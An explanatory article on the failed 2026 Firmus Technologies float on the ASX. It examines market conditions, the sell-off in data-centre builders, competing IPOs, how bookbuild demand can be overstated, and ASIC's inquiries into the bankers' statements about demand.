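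Anthropic raised more than 16 times what Firmus had sought, in a weaker market. By mid-November the S&P 500 was about 3 per cent below its 8 October close and the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, was about 9 per cent lower, judging by the index levels on 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026). It is hard to argue that markets were too rough for Firmus in October, or that investors had lost interest in AI, when they paid more than the asking price for Anthropic six weeks later.

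But Anthropic sells AI to users and pays others for much of its computing, while Firmus supplies computing and has to borrow to build data centres. Most of the companies in the table that build or own data centres struggled to sell shares, and those that did raise money often had to offer investors a low price, high interest or a right to repayment.

### A sell-off in companies that borrow to build

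Share prices on 8 October showed the same division. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, compared companies that borrow heavily for AI data centres with the wider technology market. During the day's trading, the neocloud CoreWeave was down 7 per cent, its competitor Nebius 6 per cent and the software and cloud company Oracle 5 per cent. A broad fund of cloud-computing shares was down less than 1 per cent.

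The next week was much worse. CoreWeave's shares fell 17 per cent and Nebius's 18 per cent, and Nvidia lost about US$270 billion of market value, according to 董 in *澳大利亚数据中心IPO连环折戟*, also on Wallstreetcn. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the failed floats and borrowing difficulties of Firmus, AirTrunk and others had hurt the company's shares. He argued that those companies had tried to raise huge sums without CoreWeave's revenue and scale.

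Intrator may have been right that Firmus's failure spread, but he also had a reason to look for causes outside his own company, CoreWeave. *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) attributed that week's share price falls to CoreWeave's debt. Its bonds were trading below 80 cents on the dollar, and a buyer at that price would earn nearly 15 per cent a year if CoreWeave paid in full. Lenders evidently saw a serious risk of default.

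Some safer bonds had fallen too. Those for Hyperion, a data-centre project backed by Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl, had dropped from above face value in July to about 92 cents on the dollar. A general rise in interest rates may account for much of this, because a long-dated bond loses roughly 8 per cent of its value when its yield rises by three-quarters of a percentage point. CoreWeave's yield of almost 15 per cent is far too high for general interest rates to explain.

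The selling continued after two more pieces of bad news. EconoTimes' *Nebius, CoreWeave and Iren Fall More Than 4% in Premarket Trade* (2026) reported on 26 October that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, thought debt markets had nearly stopped lending to companies with little revenue beyond AI data centres. He predicted that few neoclouds would survive. Moadel's *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (2026) reported that CoreWeave fell another 11 per cent four days later, after spending announcements by Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, worried investors.

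Musk overstated the problem, since Firmus was discussing borrowing up to US$4 billion a month later. Still, investors were clearly treating data-centre builders differently from other AI companies. None of the four explanations quite fits this. The problem extended beyond Firmus, but it was much narrower than a fall in the market or a loss of interest in AI.

### Whether buyers were waiting for something better

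Investors who wanted data centres in South-East Asia had an alternative to Firmus. On 25 September, before Firmus had set its price, BNN Bloomberg's *Data centre IPO hopefuls brave tougher market as investor scrutiny grows* (2026) reported that DayOne, Firmus's partner on Batam, planned to list in the United States as soon as November. DayOne filed for the listing on 5 October, the day before Firmus's bookbuild opened, according to The Star's *DayOne Data Centers files for US IPO* (2026).

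DayOne and Firmus sought to raise similar amounts, but DayOne was a much larger business. It had 962 MW in service, about 21 times as much as Firmus, and earned US$512 million in the first half of 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*. That was ten times what Firmus had earned in the full year to June. Yet DayOne was aiming for a valuation of about US$20 billion, a third less than Firmus.

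DayOne earns less per megawatt because customers install their own servers. But it also doesn't have to buy chips that soon lose value, and its take-or-pay contracts usually last 10 to 15 years. DayOne has a serious weakness of its own, since the Chinese company ByteDance provided nearly 70 per cent of its revenue. A careful fund manager might not have bought either company, but one choosing between them had good reason to wait a month and compare the prices.

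Anthropic was a bigger competitor for investors' money. By 8 October there were reports that it could launch its float in November, and a fund that wanted a large holding might have kept cash ready. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20 per cent of its shares for individual investors, which still left about US$65 billion to be raised from institutions. Firmus also faced competition for loans. It needed to borrow up to US$30 billion, and Broadcom, a chip designer, was in early talks to borrow US$50 billion from the same kind of lender to help OpenAI pay for custom chips.

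Competition of this sort lets buyers demand a lower price, but a company can still sell shares at that price, as Accelevation did in September. Competition also doesn't easily explain why Coatue dropped out. Coatue had known for months which other companies were planning to list, and it was one of DayOne's two largest shareholders, with about 19.5 per cent. It still reportedly placed an order for Firmus shares by Monday, then cut or cancelled it by Wednesday.

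### How CoreWeave completed its float

CoreWeave had faced similar doubts in March 2025. It planned to raise up to US$2.7 billion by selling 49 million shares at US$47 to US$55 each. When orders fell short, it sold 37.5 million shares at US$40 and raised US$1.5 billion. The price was 22 per cent below the middle of the range. Firmus's bankers reportedly proposed a slightly deeper cut, from A$11 to A$8.25.

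CoreWeave listed in a weaker market than Firmus faced. The Nasdaq Composite was about 14 per cent below its previous peak on the day CoreWeave's shares began trading, but was close to a record in October 2026.

CoreWeave's shares finished their first day at US$40 and rose above US$180 in June 2025, but have since lost most of that gain. The price was US$64.97 on 16 October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Leads a Broad Sell-Off in Compute and Data-Center Stocks* (2026), and fell further later that month. Investors who bought in the float were still 62 per cent ahead on 16 October. They would have been 18 per cent ahead if they had paid US$55, the top of the original range.

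If Firmus had cut its price and the number of shares by the same proportions, it would have sold about 494 million shares at A$8.60 and raised roughly A$4.3 billion, nearly enough to cover its planned spending on servers.

CoreWeave's position was different. Its revenue in 2024 was US$1.9 billion, so hesitant investors had a business to value at the lower price. It was selling less than a tenth of the company, compared with about 16 per cent for Firmus, so a low price cost its owners relatively little. It also needed to repay loans.

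CoreWeave's large backers also behaved differently from Firmus's. Nvidia agreed to buy US$250 million of CoreWeave's shares at US$40 each, a sixth of the offer. Firmus had reserved about half its shares for existing investors, but Coatue, one of the most important of them, was cutting its order. Other fund managers could reasonably wonder whether Coatue knew something about Firmus that they did not.

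Firmus's bankers seem to have proposed a much deeper price cut than CoreWeave's did. Colliander reports that they eventually put forward an option at A$5.50 a share, half the original price. That would have valued the existing owners' shares at about US$12.8 billion, roughly a fifth above the valuation they had accepted in August, but a week earlier they had been expecting A$11 a share. Colliander, citing Bloomberg, says Firmus was considering a private round of US$2 billion to US$3 billion as an alternative.

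The board may come to regret turning down A$8.25, if investors were in fact willing to pay it. CoreWeave's shares fell about 26 per cent between the close on 7 October and the price on 16 October. A similar fall from A$11 would have taken Firmus's shares to about A$8.10 before they were due to list. By then A$8.25 would have looked like a fair price for a neocloud, and anyone negotiating a private round with Firmus could cite CoreWeave's fall to argue for a lower price.

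### The limits of the Australian market

Australia has a large pool of savings but little recent experience of floats this big. In May, *ASX prepares for A$12bn Firmus Technologies IPO* (Colquhoun, 2026) described several sluggish years for Australian floats and some signs of recovery. The A$12 billion in the title was presumably the expected valuation. By October, Firmus was seeking a valuation more than three times as high.

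A shortage of money in Australia cannot explain the failure by itself. The country's pension funds, which invest compulsory contributions from wages, manage more than A$4 trillion, so the whole float came to less than 0.2 per cent of their assets. But a few dozen large funds hold much of that money, and when one of them refuses to invest, the banks cannot easily replace its order with many small ones. UniSuper refused because its chief investment officer, John Pearce, found Firmus's story compelling but not its valuation. He later called the withdrawal a disappointment, which may mean he wanted Firmus to list at a lower price.

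Pension funds had some reason to buy even if they had doubts. A regulator tests their returns against market indices every year, and a fund that fails twice in a row cannot accept new members. If Firmus had made up 1 per cent of the Australian index and then doubled in price, a fund with A$40 billion in Australian shares and none in Firmus would have fallen A$400 million behind the index. However, the same fund would have beaten the index if Firmus had fallen, and it could wait and buy shares after the listing.

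The ASX has few AI companies, which should have helped Firmus. But local funds could already buy shares in NextDC, the established data-centre company, which had annual revenue of nearly A$500 million, a profit of A$82 million and a lower valuation than Firmus was seeking. They could also buy shares in suppliers. The lack of choice made these shares volatile. Maas fell 45 per cent in the week to 14 October, and the electrical contractor SKS Technologies fell 20.5 per cent in a day. American institutions could already buy CoreWeave, Nebius and many others at home, so they had no special reason to want an Australian listing. Firmus needed their orders because local funds would not buy all the shares on offer.

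Earlier Australian floats of this size had been easier to understand. In 1997 the government sold a third of Telstra, and in 2014 it raised A$5.7 billion by selling the health insurer Medibank. Both were profitable businesses with millions of Australian customers. Price still mattered, even for a company as familiar as Telstra. Its shares sold for A$3.30 in 1997 and rose quickly. The government sold more at A$7.40 in 1999 and another batch for only A$3.60 in 2006. The closest recent precedent for Firmus was DigiCo, a data-centre property trust that raised about A$2 billion in December 2024 and fell about 9 per cent on its first day.

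### The likeliest explanation

The evidence suggests that the offer failed mainly because of its price, and that growing distrust of companies that borrow heavily to build data centres made matters worse. American orders shrank while share prices were near record highs, which is strong evidence against the board's explanation. Jun Bei Liu, who manages money at the Australian firm Ten Cap, said the sellers had been too greedy and should have been more realistic.

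It is harder to tell how much of the failure was Firmus's own fault. SB Energy had already run into trouble, and AirTrunk did soon after, so a more modest builder might also have struggled in October. Ke Yan of Shenton Research told Reuters that investors were separating companies with signed customers and available power from those that only had plans. Firmus falls between the two groups because it has plenty of signed customers but few finished sites.

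DayOne's float would be the best test of how much each cause mattered. If investors pay its full US$20 billion valuation, they are still willing to buy shares in a data-centre builder that has finished sites, and Firmus's failure will look mostly due to its own problems. If they refuse, distrust of data-centre builders as a group probably mattered more than Firmus's critics thought in October.

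## What investors were told about demand

Fund managers who bid for Firmus shares on Tuesday 6 October had reason to think the offer was already popular, because the banks had reported more orders than shares, first in the term sheet and again on Monday. But by Wednesday night, too few investors were willing to pay A$11 a share. Some institutional investors later complained about the banks' conduct, and in late October ASIC disclosed that it was looking into the matter.

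The early claims could have been accurate even though the float failed, because an indicative order commits nobody to buy.

### How an oversubscribed offer can run short

Suppose a company offers 100 million shares at A$10 each. On Monday its banks hold indicative orders for 140 million shares, and on Wednesday they ask for firm bids.

| Investor | Order on Monday | Firm bid at A$10 | Firm bid at A$8 |
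|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shareholder | 50 million | 20 million | 30 million |
| Foreign fund | 40 million | 20 million | 25 million |
| Pension fund | 20 million | None | 20 million |
| Short-term traders | 20 million | None | 10 million |
| A broker's private clients | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total | 140 million | 50 million | 95 million |

The foreign fund wanted only 20 million shares but asked for 40 million because it expected the banks to give it half of what it ordered. The pension fund told the banks on Monday that it would pay no more than A$8, but they included its order in the total. The traders hoped to sell at a profit on the first day and dropped out when that began to look doubtful. Even after a price cut of a fifth, the company fell slightly short of selling all its shares.

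The total also depends heavily on one investor. Without the existing shareholder, Monday's orders come to 90 million, which is less than the offer.

Such a book can shrink quickly. If the existing shareholder cuts its order, the foreign fund may receive all 40 million shares it asked for, twice as many as it wants, so it has to cut its order too. Reports of strong demand make the book grow, because investors then expect to receive fewer shares than they ask for and so ask for more. The banks can then report even stronger demand.

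Orders that depended on a lower price were probably a smaller part of the problem at Firmus, at least by Monday, because the company had set the price at A$11 four days earlier. Inflated orders and changes of mind are more likely causes. Coatue and other American institutions reportedly cut or withdrew their orders, which is consistent with both explanations. These reports also give the banks some support, because they imply that the orders had been placed.

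### The half reserved for existing investors

Ngui reported on 5 October, in *Australia's Firmus to allocate half of up to $5.5 billion IPO*, that Firmus planned to allocate about half the shares, including the over-allotment option, to existing shareholders. The two people who described the plan said the shares would go to "selected existing strategic and financial investors" but did not name them. A strategic investor usually has a business relationship with the company, as Nvidia does. Coatue and Blackstone would count as financial investors.

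A plan to allocate shares to investors does not oblige them to buy. In some markets, such as Hong Kong, "cornerstone" investors sign binding agreements before an offer opens, and the prospectus names them. There are no public reports of such agreements at Firmus, and if Coatue could withdraw its order, that order was not binding.

With half the basic offer reserved for existing investors, new investors would have owned only about 8 per cent of Firmus. The arrangement could also make demand look much safer than it was. Suppose existing investors ordered their full half, A$3.6 billion, and new investors ordered A$5 billion. Total orders would be A$8.6 billion, more than the A$7.1 billion offer. If existing investors then bought only A$1.5 billion, new investors would have to buy A$5.6 billion to fill the offer, which is more than they ordered. If new investors also wanted only half of what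 they ordered, the offer would be A$3.1 billion short.

Unlike outsiders, existing investors also had gains to protect. Shares bought for US$100 million in August would have been worth about US$245 million at the float price. An investor who held them might sensibly have spent another US$50 million to help the float succeed, even if it thought A$11 was a little too high. Orders from outsiders were therefore better evidence that the price was fair, but a fund manager who heard only the total could not tell how much of the demand came from them.

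### What the bankers wrote

On 8 October, the day the bookbuild closed, the Australian Financial Review's Rear Window column published a story about bankers' emails, under a headline saying they raised "serious questions". Information Age, linking to that story, reported that the float's underwriters and brokers had claimed investor interest was "well in excess of the offer size". AAP's *Corporate watchdog to probe failed $44b Firmus float* (2026) reports that, before the price was cut, the broker Morgans emailed clients to say the offer was oversubscribed. That email may be one of those in the Rear Window story.

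Neither Information Age nor AAP reports the size of the order book when the bankers sent their emails, and that size matters more than the emails' tone. In the invented example, a banker's statement that orders exceeded the offer would have been true on Monday but false by a wide margin on Wednesday.

"Indicative orders exceed the offer" leaves open how many investors will eventually buy, while "The offer is oversubscribed at A$11" suggests that enough of them have agreed to that price. A client might draw the same conclusion from either, but a fund manager who knows how bookbuilds work would probably notice the word "indicative".

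On 5 October The Bull made a similar claim to private investors, telling its readers that demand had already "blown past the base offer size". Even if that was correct, orders might not have covered the over-allotment option as well. Most private investors could not independently check the order book.

### ASIC's inquiries

Dave Sharma, a Liberal senator, wrote to ASIC's chair, Sarah Court, about institutional investors' concerns over the joint lead managers. Court replied on 28 October. According to Reuters' *Australia’s corporate regulator probes Firmus IPO bankers, The Australian reports* (2026), she wrote that ASIC was "making targeted inquiries" of those banks and was aware of questions about the accuracy of what they had told institutional and wholesale investors.

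Court gave more detail the next day at a Senate estimates hearing, where senators question public officials. AAP reported that ASIC was looking at the Morgans email and similar correspondence, and at whether the banks had a reasonable basis for what they said about demand. ASIC was also asking how Morgans managed potential conflicts of interest, because the broker reportedly held a significant stake in Firmus.

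ASIC had not opened a formal investigation, in which it could require people to answer questions under oath. Court said the float's failure did not necessarily indicate wrongdoing or a market failure. But she called it "a very significant event" that ASIC needed to examine carefully (Murdoch 2026, *Australia’s corporate regulator probing failed $5 billion Firmus IPO*).

Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Bank of America declined to comment to Reuters on the inquiries. Morgans did not immediately respond. Neither Reuters nor AAP reported a response from Firmus. ASIC does not appear to have announced a formal investigation or any finding against the banks since October.

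Court was more reassuring about Maas Group, the Firmus supplier and shareholder whose shares had plunged and gone into a trading halt. Listed companies must promptly tell the market about information likely to affect their share price. She wrote in her letter that Maas appeared to have kept the market informed through its announcements and its answers to the ASX.

### The rules on statements about demand

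Australian law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in connection with shares and other financial products. The ban covers conduct that is likely to mislead, even if no one meant to deceive. A statement can break the law by leaving out something important. In the invented example, a banker could truthfully report orders for 140 million shares but still mislead a client by implying that all the investors had accepted the A$10 price.

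Banks and brokers that hold a financial services licence must also provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and have adequate arrangements for managing conflicts of interest. A broker that owns shares in a company it is helping to float stands to gain if the float succeeds, so it has a reason to talk up demand. ASIC is interested in what Morgans did to manage the conflict, because owning the shares is not itself a breach.

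ASIC's more detailed guidance is in Report 605, *Allocations in equity raising transactions* (2018), which followed a review of how Australian firms allocate shares.

Report 605 focuses particularly on the word "covered". An investor told that a book is covered will think the sale is likely to go ahead and may hurry to bid. During the review, ASIC's *Reviewing allocations practices in capital raising transactions* warned firms not to use the word inappropriately to encourage bids, and to keep their messages about an offer consistent.

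According to a summary of the report by AFMA, an industry body for financial markets, firms should have a reasonable basis for saying that a book is covered. ASIC drew attention to bids from a bank's employees, its own trading accounts and fund managers related to it. If an offer of 100 million shares attracts bids for 110 million, but 20 million of those are linked to the bank in these ways, other investors want only 90 million and the offer can't be filled without the bank-linked bids. No public report has suggested that the banks running the Firmus float counted bids of this kind. Bids from Coatue or Nvidia would be different, because those investors were connected with Firmus and, as far as is known, not with the banks.

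In announcing the report, ASIC (2018) also recommended that firms improve the accuracy and timing of their messages, including updates, and review whether earlier information was correct, especially about demand. A bank that told clients on Monday that an offer was oversubscribed would have a strong reason to send a correction if large orders disappeared on Tuesday. It is less clear how much investors must be told when an offer falls short. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *ASIC's Report 605 allocations in equity capital transactions* notes that the report gives almost no guidance on when a shortfall requires disclosure.

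The "better practices" in Report 605 are not laws. The Law Council of Australia's *ASIC Report 605 on Allocations in Equity Raising Transactions* argued that a firm should not be considered deficient just because its compliance staff did not follow all of these practices, particularly the review of bookbuild messages. AFMA similarly wanted managers, not compliance staff, to remain responsible for running an offer. A bank that did not check an email as ASIC recommends might therefore have done nothing unlawful. But if the email was misleading, not having checked it would make it harder for the bank to argue that it had a reasonable basis for what it wrote.

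### What a breach would require

To show that the banks broke the law, ASIC would need their messages and a record of the order book when each was sent. Court's letter refers to questions about whether the information was accurate, properly qualified and reasonably based when the banks provided it. If the banks held orders for more than 645 million shares on Monday and had no reason to doubt them, Wednesday's withdrawals would not make Monday's message misleading.

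The banks' position would be weaker if they told clients that demand was strong without mentioning that they knew many orders were inflated, or that large investors were already wavering. All banks expect some inflation in early orders, so ASIC would probably have to show that the banks gave investors a false impression of this order book, not just that some orders were inflated.

Courts also consider how the intended audience would have understood a message. A professional fund manager knows that early orders often shrink and can ask the banks how many are firm. A private client is more likely to take "oversubscribed" at face value, so an email that would be acceptable for fund managers could mislead private clients. That may be one reason ASIC is interested in the email from Morgans, which has many private clients.

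To establish misleading conduct, ASIC would not have to prove that anyone lost money. Investors seeking compensation would have to prove a loss, which would be difficult for those who bid in the float because Firmus withdrew it before issuing any shares. Investors who bought Maas shares in the days before the price fell have more obvious losses, but they would have to show that a misleading message about Firmus caused them to buy.
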